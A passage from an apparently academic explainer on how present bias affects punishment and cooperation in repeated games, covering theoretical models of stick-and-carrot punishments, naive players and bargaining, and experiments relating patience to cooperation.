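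Instalments avoid this problem if the partner resumes cooperation after the first payment and stops cooperating if the player misses a payment. Three payments of 1, starting now, cost 1 + 0.48 + 0.384 = 1.86 in present value, less than the 2.4 the player gets from cooperation. At each later date, not paying would save the player 1 but lose it at least 1.92 in later benefits, so it keeps paying.

The partner could also reward the player for punishing. If the punisher may defect without penalty in a quarter of later rounds, chosen by a public random signal, it averages 1.25 per round. When it has to punish, that is worth 2.4 × 1.25 = 3, just enough to offset the loss from punishing. The partner's average falls to 0.5 per round, worth 1.2, which is still enough to make it cooperate when both players have β = 0.6.

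### Stick-and-carrot punishments

A punishment can also hurt everyone who takes part, such as when all the firms in a cartel flood the market. Obara and Park study such punishments in the symmetric games described earlier, where some actions are worse for everyone than the one-round equilibrium. All players must act alike after every history, so the player who cheated suffers the same loss as those who punish it.

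In a stick-and-carrot punishment, one very bad round (the stick) is followed by a better outcome (the carrot), as in the harshest punishments of the last section. If anyone refuses to play the stick round, the punishment starts again.

In the earlier example of two partners, an effort of a gives both partners a and takes a²/2 from the one who makes it. During the stick, neither makes any effort, so each gets 0 instead of the 1.5 they get in the one-round equilibrium. Either could get 0.5 by making an effort of 1 alone, so each gives up 0.5 by taking part in the punishment.

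A partner that refuses to take part gains 0.5 now but gets the stick next round instead of the carrot. It therefore takes part if 0.5 is at most βδ times the difference between the carrot and the stick. With δ = 0.8, that difference must be at least 0.625 without present bias and at least about 1.04 with β = 0.6.

A better carrot makes the punishment a weaker threat, because a partner deciding whether to cheat values the punishment from the next round on, with a weight of 1 − δ on the stick and δ on the carrot. The punishment is worth 0.5 to an exponential player. This is the minmax payoff, since a partner can always get at least 0.5 by making an effort of 1. At β = 0.6, the punishment is worth 0.83. The table shows the harshest punishment of this kind for several values of β.

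| β, with δ = 0.8 | Effort during the stick | Stick payoff | Carrot payoff | Value of the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Below β = 0.5, the partners use a milder stick than they could, and the gap between stick and carrot narrows. A harsher stick lowers what a partner can get by refusing, which favours a wide gap. This is the only effect for exponential players. Present bias adds an opposing effect that favours a narrow gap because, as the last section showed, a slightly milder stick allows a large enough cut in the carrot to make the threat harsher overall. Between β = 1 and β = 0.5, the first effect is stronger in this game, so the stick stays as harsh as possible and the carrot has to rise.

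Even so, strongly present-biased partners benefit from costly punishments. With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.6, they can sustain an effort of 1.62 by threatening to return permanently to the one-round equilibrium. The harshest stick-and-carrot punishment raises this to 1.79.

### Why greater patience doesn't bring the punishment down to the minmax payoff

Let c be what a player gains by refusing the stick. The smallest carrot that persuades it to take part is the stick payoff plus c/(βδ). Weighting the stick by 1 − δ and the carrot by δ gives

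value of the punishment = stick payoff + c/β.

The long-run factor δ has cancelled out because more patient players will accept a smaller carrot but also give it more weight when deciding whether to cheat. Once δ is high enough for players to sustain the carrot, raising δ further doesn't make the punishment harsher.

When β = 1, the formula gives the stick payoff plus c, which is what a player would get in that round by refusing. The harshest stick reduces this to the minmax payoff. When β is below 1, c/β is larger than c, so a punished player gets more than the minmax payoff even as δ approaches 1. The players could avoid this extra term only by choosing a stick that no player would gain by refusing in that round. That stick is the one-round equilibrium, which gives more than the minmax payoff in these games.

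The harshest punishment therefore becomes milder as present bias gets stronger. The introduction to the 2015 working paper states the opposite, but the formula derived later in it matches the calculation here. In the 2017 published version, Obara and Park again report that the worst punishment payoff can stay above the minmax payoff for very patient present-biased players.

Playing more often has a different effect from being more patient. If present bias fades gradually over a fixed period, such as a day, then shortening the rounds from hours to minutes almost eliminates the bias between one round and the next. Obara and Park find that, as the rounds become very short, the payoff from the harshest punishment in which payoffs never fall approaches the minmax payoff. The β–δ model cannot represent this change if β stays the same as the rounds shorten.

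### Why the worst punishment can cycle

Under β–δ discounting, present bias affects only the comparison between the current round and later ones. If the bias lasts longer, the harshest punishment can become more complicated. Suppose the weights on successive rounds are 1, 0.48, 0.23 and 0.18, with each later weight 0.8 times the one before. The weights now fall unusually sharply over the first two steps instead of only the first.

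In a punishment made up of a stick followed by a constant carrot, the payoff in the first carrot round can be raised by 0.1 in exchange for lower payoffs later. If the player who has to take the stick gives that round a weight of 0.48 and all later rounds a total weight of 1.15, the increase is worth 0.048 to them. The other players can then lower every later payoff by about 0.042 (0.048 / 1.15), and this player will still take part.

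A player deciding one round earlier whether to cheat weights the same payoffs by 0.23 and 0.92. To this player, the change is worth 0.23 × 0.1 − 0.92 × 0.042, or about −0.015, so it makes the threat harsher. With β–δ weights, the two players would agree on the relative value of these rounds, and the change would make no difference.

The players can therefore make a constant carrot harsher by giving more of it at the start and less later. This decline cannot continue forever, because a player who gets little now and expects even less later would rather deviate and restart the punishment. Payoffs have to jump up again to keep everyone taking part, and the same reasoning applies after each jump.

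Obara and Park prove a more general version for players whose present bias keeps fading and who give the current round a small enough share of the total weight. In the worst punishment, payoffs must fall again and again unless they settle at the lowest constant payoff that the players will accept. In the cyclical example from the last section, where the bias lasts two rounds, payoffs typically fluctuate around that level forever. Obara and Park compare this pattern to Edgeworth cycles, in which competing firms' prices fall gradually and then jump.

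Real partners would probably find such a schedule hard to agree on. If they use only punishments in which payoffs never fall, the harshest one depends on just two numbers, the share of total weight on the current round and the share of the remaining weight on the next one. A β–δ function can match any such pair, so an observer could not tell from the players' equilibrium behaviour how long their present bias lasts.

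### Players who give extra weight to the future

Future bias, the reverse of present bias, corresponds to a β above 1 in the β–δ model. It makes harsh punishments easier to carry out, because the player who takes the stick gives extra weight to the carrot that follows. In the effort game with β = 1.5, the stick payoff is 0 and c is 0.5, so the punishment is worth 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, which is below the minmax payoff of 0.5.

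A partner can end up with less than 0.5, even though it could get at least that much in every round by always making an effort of 1. Every self would like to do this if its later selves did the same. But under Strotz–Pollak equilibrium each self takes its later behaviour as given. A self that refuses the stick on its own only postpones the carrot, so no self refuses.

When players are future-biased, their worst punishment can be several rounds of the harshest stick, followed by a return to the best cooperation they can sustain. With β = 1.5 and δ = 0.8, the stick lasts about eight rounds without effort. That number grows without limit as δ approaches 1. When players have a long-lasting present bias, their worst punishment cannot always follow such a simple pattern.

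### Consistency with the folk theorem

At β = 0.6, partners who must act alike cannot hold each other's payoffs below 0.83, although the folk theorem allows payoffs down to just above the minmax payoff of 0.5. The two results are consistent because the folk theorem lets players act differently from one another.

If all partners must act alike, the one who cheated has to join in its own punishment by making no effort, and it does so only in return for a reward. If partners can take different roles, the punisher makes no effort while the punished partner makes an effort of 1 and gets exactly 0.5 in every round. That effort is already the punished partner's best response, so it needs no reward.

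The punisher gets 1 in each round and could get 1.5 by making an effort of 1 as well. Suppose the partners would then swap roles permanently. The punisher would gain 0.5 once and lose 0.5 in every later round. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, the discounted losses add up to 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, which is more than the gain, so it keeps punishing. In this game the arrangement works whenever the weights on later rounds add up to at least 1.

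Chade and colleagues note that the strategies Fudenberg and Maskin used to prove the folk theorem also work under β–δ discounting. In games with more than two players, the other players hold down the deviator's payoff for a time, and the punishers then get slightly higher payoffs than they would have otherwise. Bernergård extends both this theorem and a later version by Abreu, Dutta and Smith to present-biased players.

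### Who pays to punish free-riders

In experiments, many people punish someone they will never meet again, even at a loss to themselves. These models rule that out because they assume that players care only about their own payoffs. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* cites neurobiological evidence that people enjoy punishing wrongdoers. Because the pleasure is immediate, β does not reduce it. In the earlier example, satisfaction worth 0.6 would reduce the punisher's net loss from 3 to 2.4, which is enough for it to carry out its threat. Impatience could therefore make some people more willing to punish.

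Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2012), in *Patient and impatient punishers of free-riders*, tested how patience relates to punishment among 160 residents of small towns in southern Spain. Participants played once in anonymous groups of four. Each had €10 and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally, so each euro contributed returned only 50 cents to the contributor. After seeing the contributions, each player could spend up to €3 on punishment, and each euro spent reduced another player's earnings by €3.

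To measure patience, the researchers offered each participant 20 choices between €150 in one month and a larger amount, from €151.50 to €225, in seven months. They calculated an annual hyperbolic discount rate, k, from the point where the participant switched to the later amount.

Sixty participants punished someone at least once, spending €124 in total to destroy €372. Patience and contributions together predicted who would punish, but neither did alone. The table gives the chance of punishing that the study's statistical model predicts at the extremes of the sample, where the differences are largest.

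| | Gave €8 less than the rest of the group's average | Gave €6.67 more than the rest of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient (k = 0.02) | 1% | 81% |
| Most impatient (k = 1.21) | 49% | 20% |

Punishers who had contributed a lot tended to be patient, while those who had contributed little tended to be impatient. Both groups mostly punished people who gave little. Espín and colleagues suggest that patient cooperators punish for the long-term good of the group, and that impatient free-riders punish to get ahead. Each euro spent on punishment reduces the target's earnings by €3, so the punisher gains €2 relative to the target. They cite as support earlier experiments in which free-riders stopped punishing when it could not improve their relative position, while the cost barely affected cooperators.

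Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, also found that people inclined to free-ride will pay to punish others. They first classified participants by how they tended to respond to others' cooperation, so the free-riders who punished are less likely to have been cooperative people who contributed little on one occasion.

Experiments with the ultimatum game fit the distinction between two kinds of punisher. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, which leaves both with nothing. Earlier research had found that impatient people reject low offers more often. In a large survey experiment where everyone played both roles, Espín and co-authors found that impatient people also made lower offers, so at least some of their rejections seem to come from spite or competitiveness rather than concern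 for fairness.

Evidence from fishermen is harder to fit into this pattern. More than two thirds of those who were impulsive in a choice between earlier and later rewards said they would denounce others for catching even very few small fish, compared with fewer than half of the patient ones. Fishermen who contributed more in a public goods experiment also said they were more willing to denounce others. But the fishermen only said what they would do, whereas the participants in Spain paid real money. Denouncing someone may also have different consequences for the punisher than giving up earnings does.

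Punishing on impulse is different from being impatient about money. In *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games*, players took longer on average to choose punishment than to cooperate or defect, and time pressure did not reduce how often they punished. Retaliation tended to be faster than punishment meant to encourage cooperation or reduce inequality. This again suggests that people punish for different reasons, but decision times do not show how people discount later rewards.

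None of these experiments shows whether present-biased people abandon threats they meant to carry out. In the Spanish experiment, both payments in every choice were at least a month away, so k does not measure a β–δ player's present bias. The game also had no later rounds in which punishment could restore cooperation. A direct test would ask players in a repeated game which penalty they plan to impose, then let them reconsider after a partner defects. Some would pay the cost immediately and others a week later, with no chance to cancel. If present bias makes players abandon threats, they should keep to their plans more often when the payment comes later.

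## What happens when players wrongly expect to be patient later

A naive player expects its present bias to disappear, so its plans rely on patience it won't have. It may threaten a punishment that it will later be too impatient to carry out, or cheat a partner while intending to restore cooperation afterwards. This mistake can permanently end cooperation that the player wanted to keep.

### Peace postponed one round at a time

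Suppose a naive player with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8 has been cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner in the running game. If it defects, it can later restore cooperation by cooperating while the partner is still defecting. It loses 1 in that round, and mutual cooperation resumes in the next.

| Plan | Payoffs | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 3.40 |
| Defect once, make peace next round | 2, −1, 1, 1, … | 3.44 |
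| Defect, make peace one round later than that | 2, 0, −1, 1, … | 3.15 |

The player prefers to defect once, by a margin of 0.04, because βδ is just below the 1/2 that tit-for-tat needs to deter defection. It expects to make peace next round because it thinks it will then discount by δ alone, which would make peace worth −1 + 4 = 3 immediately and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 after another round's delay.

When the next round arrives, the player is still present-biased. Making peace at once is worth −1 + 0.6 × 4 = 1.40, and making peace a round later is worth 0.48 × 3 = 1.44. The player waits, again for a gain of 0.04, and again expects to make peace next round. It faces the same choice in every later round, so cooperation never returns. By its original preferences, the player ends up with 2 instead of the 3.40 it would have got by cooperating throughout.

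A player gains as much from starting the conflict as from prolonging it, because the partner's current move adds the same amount to the player's payoff whether the player cooperates or defects. The player therefore faces the same decision in both cases, so a naive player who is tempted to defect once will never make peace.

*Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of lecture notes on O'Donoghue and Rabin's theory, defines procrastination as waiting when a time-consistent person would act. The player procrastinates in this sense, because an exponential player with the same δ would make peace at once.

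A small misjudgement is enough to cause this. Suppose the player knows it will be present-biased but overestimates its future β. If it believes that β will be above 0.625, it still expects its next self to make peace at once. A player whose β is 0.6 but who believes it will be 0.63 therefore behaves exactly like one who expects no bias.

The same naive player would cooperate with a grim-trigger partner, because it could not plan to make peace after defecting. The mistake is possible here because the partner is forgiving.

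### When a sophisticated player makes peace

A sophisticated player that has defected must also decide when to make peace, but it predicts its later selves' choices correctly. If peace will last, making it immediately is worth 1.40. The value of waiting depends on what the next self will do.

| When the next self would make peace | Value of waiting now | Better choice now |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1.44 | Wait |
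| After one more round | 1.15 | Make peace |
| After two more rounds | 0.92 | Make peace |

The player therefore accepts a delay of one round but not two. In one consistent pattern, it makes peace only in every second round after a defection. It makes peace in those rounds because its next self would wait, and the delay would then be two rounds. In the other rounds it waits, because its next self will make peace after a delay of only one round.

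Whether cooperation lasts depends on how soon the player would make peace after a defection. If it would do so immediately, defecting would be worth 3.44 and cooperating only 3.40, so it would defect whenever its partner cooperated. Peace would not last, and no self would accept a loss to make it. If the player would instead let one round pass first, defecting would be worth only 3.15, so the expected delay would deter it from defecting and it would keep cooperating.

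As an earlier section noted, a sophisticated player can still get stuck in defection if it expects all its later selves to defect.

Naive players can also do better than sophisticated ones, for example against a grim-trigger partner when the last round is known. As an earlier section showed, a sophisticated player with these preferences defects in the first round, because each self foresees that the next one will defect. A naive player expects to cooperate until the last round and defect then. With two rounds left after the current one, it values cooperating at 1 + 0.48 + 2 × 0.384 = 2.25 and defecting at 2, so it cooperates. It first defects in the next-to-last round, when cooperating is worth only 1.96. In a 20-round game, the naive player gets 1 in each of the first 18 rounds, 2 in the 19th and nothing in the last, while the sophisticated player gets 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

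These results match O'Donoghue and Rabin's finding that naive players are at greater risk from immediate costs, such as the cost of making peace, and sophisticated players from immediate rewards.

### Seeing the other player's bias but not one's own

A player facing tit-for-tat needs to predict only its own later choices. When both players choose freely, each must also predict the other. Haan and Hauck (2023), in *Games with possibly naive present-biased players*, propose a way to work out what happens, which they call a perception-perfect outcome:

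1. Each player knows how present-biased both players are now and has a belief about how biased each will be later. These beliefs may be wrong, and they never change.
2. Each player assumes that the other player and all later selves share its beliefs.
3. Each player works out the subgame perfect equilibrium that follows from its own beliefs and makes the move that this equilibrium prescribes for it.
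4. In the next period, both players repeat the calculation, starting from what actually happened.

The two players may therefore be following different equilibria, and each may wrongly predict the other's move and its own later choices. In the last section's example, a naive player sincerely threatens a punishment that will reduce its own payoff by 3. If the partner also believes the player will carry out the threat, the partner cooperates and the threat is never tested. If the partner foresees the player's later bias, the partner defects, and the player finds that it no longer wants to punish.

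Haan and Hauck concentrate on players who foresee the other player's bias but not their own. They cite evidence that this is common, including a classroom survey by Fedyk. Students expected to finish their work 22 days before a deadline and thought their classmates would finish 9 days before it. They handed it in 7 days before the deadline on average.

The paper first applies the idea to a common pool, a stock that both players can draw on. In each of two periods, each player takes as much as it wants, and in a third the players split what is left equally. The table gives the paper's numerical example, in which β = 0.5, δ = 1 and consuming an amount c is worth c^(1/3).

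| Players | Each takes in period 1 | Each takes in period 2 | Left after period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 29.8% | 14.9% | 40.4% |
| Biased, naive about both | 40.3% | 8.6% | 19.3% |
| Biased, sophisticated about both | 41.1% | 7.9% | 17.8% |
| Biased, naive only about themselves | 47.8% | 2.0% | 4.4% |

Players who are naive only about themselves nearly exhaust the pool in the first period. By Haan and Hauck's formulas, each expects to hold back in the second period and get only 22% of what remains, while the other takes 62%, so it takes a lot in the first. It also expects the other player to take only 34.5% in the first period, because the other has a large share to look forward to. Both reason this way, so little is left in the second period, when each turns out to be impatient and takes 44% of it.

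This outcome is worth 0.984 to each player by their first-period preferences, compared with 1.065 for sophisticated players and 1.070 for those who are naive about both. Sophisticated players do slightly worse than fully naive ones because each also takes more to get ahead of the other. Haan and Hauck prove that the order of first-period consumption in the table holds for any β below 1 and any exponent between 0 and 1, but the welfare comparison comes only from the example.

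The second application is bargaining. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize of 1, and each rejection delays agreement by a round. Suppose both have β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, and each wrongly expects to be patient later but correctly expects the other to stay impatient. The first player therefore offers the second only 0.16. The second expects to get 0.84 by proposing next round, which is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.84 ≈ 0.4 now, so it refuses. The same thing happens in the next round with the roles reversed, and they never agree.

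Bargaining breaks down here because each player expects to be more patient than the other thinks it will be. Present bias alone does not cause the breakdown, since the second player would accept an initial offer of 0.32 if both players foresaw both biases, or 0.27 if both overlooked them. If each player correctly foresees the other's bias, even slight optimism about its own future patience prevents agreement forever.

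The prediction depends on players learning nothing from repeated rejections. Haan and Hauck acknowledge that players who learned might agree after a long delay. Their method is also harder to apply to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which can have many equilibria even when beliefs are correct. The method does not determine which equilibrium each player expects.

### Beliefs about what the other player believes

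In Haan and Hauck's method, a player who foresees the other's bias assumes that the other foresees it too. They give an example, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, in which this assumption changes the result.

Player A can end the game, which gives both players 10 immediately, or let player B decide. B can then choose 24 for A and 9 for himself in the next period, or postpone the decision. If B postpones, his next self can take 8 at once, which gives A 2, or 11 a period later, which gives A 5. That self will take the 8, because the delayed 11 is worth only 5.5 to him.

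If B foresees this, he takes the 9 and A gets 24, worth 12 to her now, so she should let him decide. If B is naive, he expects to wait for the 11, so he postpones and ends up with 8. A then gets 2, worth only 1 to her now, and she should have taken the 10. She needs to know both that B will be impatient and whether he knows it. Under Haan and Hauck's assumption, she believes he knows, so she lets him decide even if he is naive. An earlier method by Sarafidis lets her recognise that he is naive, and she takes the 10.

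Flesch, Méder and colleagues (2025), in *Time inconsistency and second-order beliefs over types in extensive-form games*, explicitly specify second-order beliefs, which are what one player thinks another believes, for example about whether someone will be patient. They find that naive players' second-order beliefs can change the solution even in relatively simple games, and apply their theory to bargaining and bank runs.

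These beliefs could affect whether a threat to punish sustains cooperation. If a naive player thinks its partner believes the threat, it expects the threat to deter the partner. If it knows the partner doubts the threat, it expects the partner to defect and may defect first, even though it still thinks it would carry out the punishment.

*Behavioral Players in a Game* shows that a model with both naive and fully rational players must give them different prior beliefs, and that private information cannot explain the difference.

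A patient player may also benefit if others think it is impatient. *Intentional time inconsistency* studies two time-consistent players who share a resource, where the first may believe the second is present-biased. It calculates when the second player gains by pretending to be biased and how much bias it should pretend to have.

### How a partner can profit from naivety

A tit-for-tat partner gains nothing from the player's naivety, because both end up with 0 in every round, but a partner who can set the terms of the relationship can benefit from it. *Long-Term Employment Relations when Agents are Present Biased* (Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz, 2016) shows how an employer could underpay a naive worker indefinitely by promising a future career.

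In their basic model, the employer discounts exponentially, knows the worker's β and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the job creates a surplus of 100 per period over what the two could get apart, and the worker has β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8. Each period, the employer offers an ordinary job and a career track. The table shows how much better or worse off the worker is than they would be outside the firm.

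| Option | This period | Later periods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | −76.8 | Free to choose again |
| Career track | −240 | +100 each |

The worker plans to take the ordinary job now and start the career track next period. The career track will be worth −240 + 400 = 160 when it starts, discounting by δ alone. That is worth 0.48 × 160 = 76.8 today, just enough to make up for the ordinary job's low pay.

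When the next period arrives, the career track costs 240 immediately and its benefits are worth only 0.6 × 400 = 240. The worker is no better off starting it than taking the ordinary job and planning to start a period later, so it postpones. (The employer can make the first career period slightly worse to avoid a tie.) The same thing happens every period, so the worker never receives the promised benefits and is always 76.8 worse off than outside the firm.

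In general, the worker loses

β(1 − β)δ²/(1 − δ) × surplus

per period. The loss is greatest at β = 0.5. A worker with β near 1 hardly postpones at all, while one with β near 0 gives the promised career too little weight to accept low pay for it. A higher δ increases the loss because it makes the career more attractive from a distance.

Job protection can hurt a naive worker in this model, because when firing is expensive, the worker has more reason to believe that the employer will honour its promise and so accepts lower pay in the meantime. The loss shrinks as a fixed retirement date approaches, because the employer has fewer future benefits to promise. Competition for workers also reduces the loss, but eliminates it only if workers have all the bargaining power.

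A sophisticated worker avoids the loss because it knows it would never start the career track, so the employer has to pay it for each period's work in that period. But Englmaier and colleagues prove that a worker who knows it is biased but underestimates how much gets the same contract as a fully naive one. Its decision to postpone depends on its actual β when the time comes, regardless of what it expected.

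Such a contract would be profitable in the model, but the evidence that employers use it is indirect. Englmaier and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than half of young people reach the occupation they expected to, but this could have many other causes. In a later model by Englmaier, Fahn and Glogowsky, the worker faces an unattractive qualification stage between low early wages and high late ones. When the worker reaches that stage, they give up the high wages for immediate rewards on another career path.

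In both models, the employer sets the contract. *Relational Contracts With Present-Biased Preferences* (Buckenmaier, Englmaier and Fahn) studies a case closer to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which no court can verify the worker's effort. Cooperation then depends on how valuable each side thinks the future relationship will be, and a naive worker may misjudge that value.

### Whether experience corrects the mistake

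A naive player regularly gets evidence that it has overestimated its future patience. Each round, the player facing tit-for-tat again fails to make peace, and the worker never starts the career track. Both could conclude that they are more present-biased than they thought.

Gradual learning may not help, though. The player facing tit-for-tat will keep postponing until its estimate of its future β falls from 1 to 0.625, close to its true value of 0.6. Englmaier and colleagues found that learning has no effect on the worker's contract unless the worker learns its β exactly.

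In bargaining, a player can also treat the other player's behaviour as evidence about its own self-control. Akin's *Time Inconsistency and Learning in Bargaining Games* (2007) considers a partly naive player who takes a rejection as a sign that its self-control problem is worse than it thought. The opponent can exploit this to get a better deal by rejecting offers until the player is more pessimistic, but each rejection also delays the opponent's own reward. Eventually the loss from delay outweighs the gain, so learning leads to agreement, probably late, rather than a permanent breakdown.

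People do not always learn from watching their own choices. In *Noisy Foresight*, a working paper later published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) gave 249 people a series of 20 investment problems. In one type of problem, the participant started with a dollar and could withdraw any part of it for 1.5 times its value. The rest stayed in a project that was equally likely to return 2.2 times its value or some multiple between 0 and 1. After seeing the result, the participant could refuse it and take back the amount left in the project instead.

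The size of the low return should not have affected how much people invested, since they could always refuse it. The researchers excluded participants who repeatedly accepted less money than they could have had, leaving 214. About 60% of these changed their investment in response to the low return, and on average people invested less when it was worse, even though they rarely accepted it when it occurred. They barely improved over the 20 problems, despite repeatedly making the right choice in the second step.

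In the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026), Kendall's explanation is that people think forwards in time and don't consider how tomorrow's choice should affect today's. In the best-fitting model, people expect their future selves to make mistakes, especially when the options are close in value.

The participants acted as if they would choose worse later than they actually did, whereas a player who is naive about present bias expects to choose better than they will. The participants also received all their payoffs at the same time, so the experiment could not measure impatience. It does show that people can repeatedly observe their own choices without using them to predict the next one. A naive player would need to use past choices in this way to learn.

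People may learn more when stakes are high. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2024) found that many contestants in a sequential game considered only how to beat the next contestant, but that choices improved over the period studied. However, these contestants had to anticipate other people's choices, which may be easier to learn than anticipating their own. In Fedyk's survey, the students' prediction was only 2 days too early for their classmates but 15 days too early for themselves, even though they had presumably faced many deadlines before.

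## Time preference and cooperation in experiments with people and animals

If discounting makes cooperation harder, patient people should cooperate more than impatient ones, and everyone should cooperate more when the rewards of cooperating come sooner or another round is more likely. Experiments mostly support the prediction about sooner rewards and likelier rounds. The evidence that patient people cooperate more is mixed, partly because the rounds in most experiments are only minutes apart, which is too short a delay for impatience about money to matter.

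### Comparing patient and impatient people

In *Delay Discounting and Performance on the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Harris (2001) asked 35 people to choose between immediate and delayed sums of money at eight delays, and estimated each person's hyperbolic discount rate k. Each person then played 40 rounds against a computer that used tit-for-tat. Each payoff was 2 points higher than in the running game.

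People with a higher k defected more often. The correlation between the logarithm of k and the share of defections was moderate, at 0.415, but the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.66. The choices used to estimate k always included an immediate reward, so k mixes present bias with general impatience.

Harris tested the psychologist Howard Rachlin's idea that people who discount steeply are more likely to defect. Like the naive player in the last section, they would have to accept an immediate loss to restore cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner.

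The broader study *Individual characteristics and behavior in repeated games* (Davis, Ivanov and Korenok, 2015) compared people's play with their patience, attitude to risk, trust, altruism, ability to plan ahead and several other traits. It found surprisingly few systematic relationships and listed patience only as a possible influence. Later researchers have cited it as evidence both that patience affects cooperation and that it doesn't. When a study tests this many traits, a weak relationship with one of them could easily be due to chance.

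Patience may matter more outside the laboratory. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, studied fishermen who share their fishing grounds. Patient fishermen used equipment less likely to exhaust the stock, as did those who contributed more to a common pot in a laboratory game. But patience was largely unrelated to contributions in the game, where nobody had to wait for the benefits. Fehr and Leibbrandt concluded that patience and cooperativeness are distinct traits.

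The fishermen's behaviour is not clear evidence about repeated cooperation either. Overfishing reduces a fisherman's own future catch as well as everyone else's, so a patient fisherman has a reason to fish less even if he expects no cooperation in return.

### Why patience about money should not matter within a session

Harris's explanation requires people to discount noticeably between one round and the next. With these payoffs, as an earlier section showed, tit-for-tat deters defection as long as the next round has a weight of at least 1/2. At the average human discount rate, k = 0.013 per day, a one-minute delay reduces a reward's value by about a thousandth of one percent. For that delay to halve the value, k would have to be 1,440 per day.

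Kim (2017), in *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, makes the related objection that most laboratory studies pay for all rounds at the end of the session, so a player has no reason to value money from an early round more than money from a late one. A correlation between patience and cooperation in such an experiment must have some other cause. Patient people might understand the game better, trust their partners more or care more about them.

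A chance that the game will end has a different effect, because it lowers the expected value of later rounds however close together they are. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2004) compared games that could continue at random with games of fixed length, and found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2024) studied repeated coordination games, in which players gain by settling on the same outcome, when the two players had different discount factors. Even small differences reduced coordination failures, because the players had an obvious way to take turns, with the less patient player getting the higher payoff first. When the differences were large, the more patient player often accepted less at the start in return for more later.

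### Playing against a known grim trigger

In experiments with human partners, a player may defect out of distrust or cooperate out of kindness. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed both motives by telling people they were playing a computer that used grim trigger and explaining exactly how it would respond. With the payoffs in this experiment, a player maximising expected earnings should always cooperate if the chance of another round is above 50% and always defect if it is below.

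The experiment tested 100 students online and 149 workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six probabilities of another round. When that probability was 10%, about 10% of the students and 26% of the Mechanical Turk workers cooperated in the first round. At 70%, the figures were 76% and 74%. The students responded much more strongly to this probability than people usually do when they play each other. This is what one would expect if uncertainty about human partners normally weakens the effect.

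Cooperation rose gradually with the chance of another round and did not jump at 50%. When the chance was 40%, more than half of the people in both groups cooperated in the first round, even though defecting paid more and there was no human partner to benefit. Only two students and one online worker made the best choice in every round. A third group of 101 students, who played longer games in a laboratory, did little better, with three choosing best in every round.

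People made many of their mistakes after the first round. More than half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, even though the computer was then certain to keep defecting. Many people also cooperated at first and then defected, apparently trying to guess which round would be the last. They did this more often as they gained experience, even though the chance of another round stayed the same throughout each game. In an ordinary experiment, a researcher could easily mistake these defections for impatience.

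Duffy and colleagues also asked people how willing they were to give up something today for a greater benefit later. Among people who scored at or below the median on a seven-question reasoning test, those who rated themselves as more patient cooperated more. Each extra point on the patience scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more cooperation among the students and 3 among the online workers, although the second result was marginally significant. Among higher scorers, patience made no detectable difference, and behaviour depended more on the chance of another round.

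Discounting cannot explain this pattern, because waiting for the next round did not delay anyone's payment. Duffy and colleagues propose that people who are less sure how to solve the problem rely more on habits from ordinary life, where patient people may be used to benefiting from cooperation. Their measure of patience is a general self-rating, so it does not separate present bias from other kinds of impatience.

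The same data make a simple explanation based on intelligence less likely. Other research has found that more intelligent people cooperate more and make fewer mistakes in repeated games with human partners. If they were also more patient, that alone could produce a correlation between patience and cooperation. But self-rated patience differed little between high and low scorers in the first two groups. High scorers also earned more without cooperating more often overall.

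### One round a week

Kim had people play one round a week and paid them for it in the same week, so that the gaps between rounds were long enough for discounting to affect their choices. He recruited 1,355 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each week the game had a 75% chance of continuing. Each player got 48 cents if both cooperated and 25 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator got 12.

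Before the game began, Kim gave each person two sets of choices between 50 cents and a larger payment a week later. The 50 cents came that week in one set and three weeks later in the other. Comparing the two sets let him estimate β separately from δ. About 71% of people had a β of 1, 16% were present-biased and 13% had the opposite bias.

Kim found that present-biased people cooperated less, but found no relationship between cooperation and δ. Over the whole experiment, a β lower by 0.1 was associated with about 4 percentage points less cooperation, though this relationship was only marginally significant in the first week.

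The result for δ is weak evidence against the theory, because a lone defector gained only 2 cents. With these payoffs, grim trigger deters anyone without present bias whose weekly discount factor is above about 0.11. The choices Kim offered could not be used to measure factors below about 0.74, so everyone he measured as having no present bias was patient enough to cooperate. Present bias would change this only if β were very low, so the threshold doesn't explain the result for present bias either. Impatience could still have mattered to people who doubted their partners, since cooperating with a defector cost them 13 cents that week.

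Kim also tested whether people abandon their plans. In the first week, one group stated what they would do the next week after each possible outcome. A week later they chose freely, without a reminder of the plan. In the third week, Kim let people revise their earlier choices between payments in that week and the next. This design, taken from a 2015 study by Halevy, can show whether someone's preferences change as a reward approaches. About 55% made the same choice as before.

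| What happened in the first week | Dropped their plan, consistent about money | Dropped their plan, inconsistent about money |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome (204 people) | 14% | 28% |
| Both players cooperated (132 people) | 4% | 22% |

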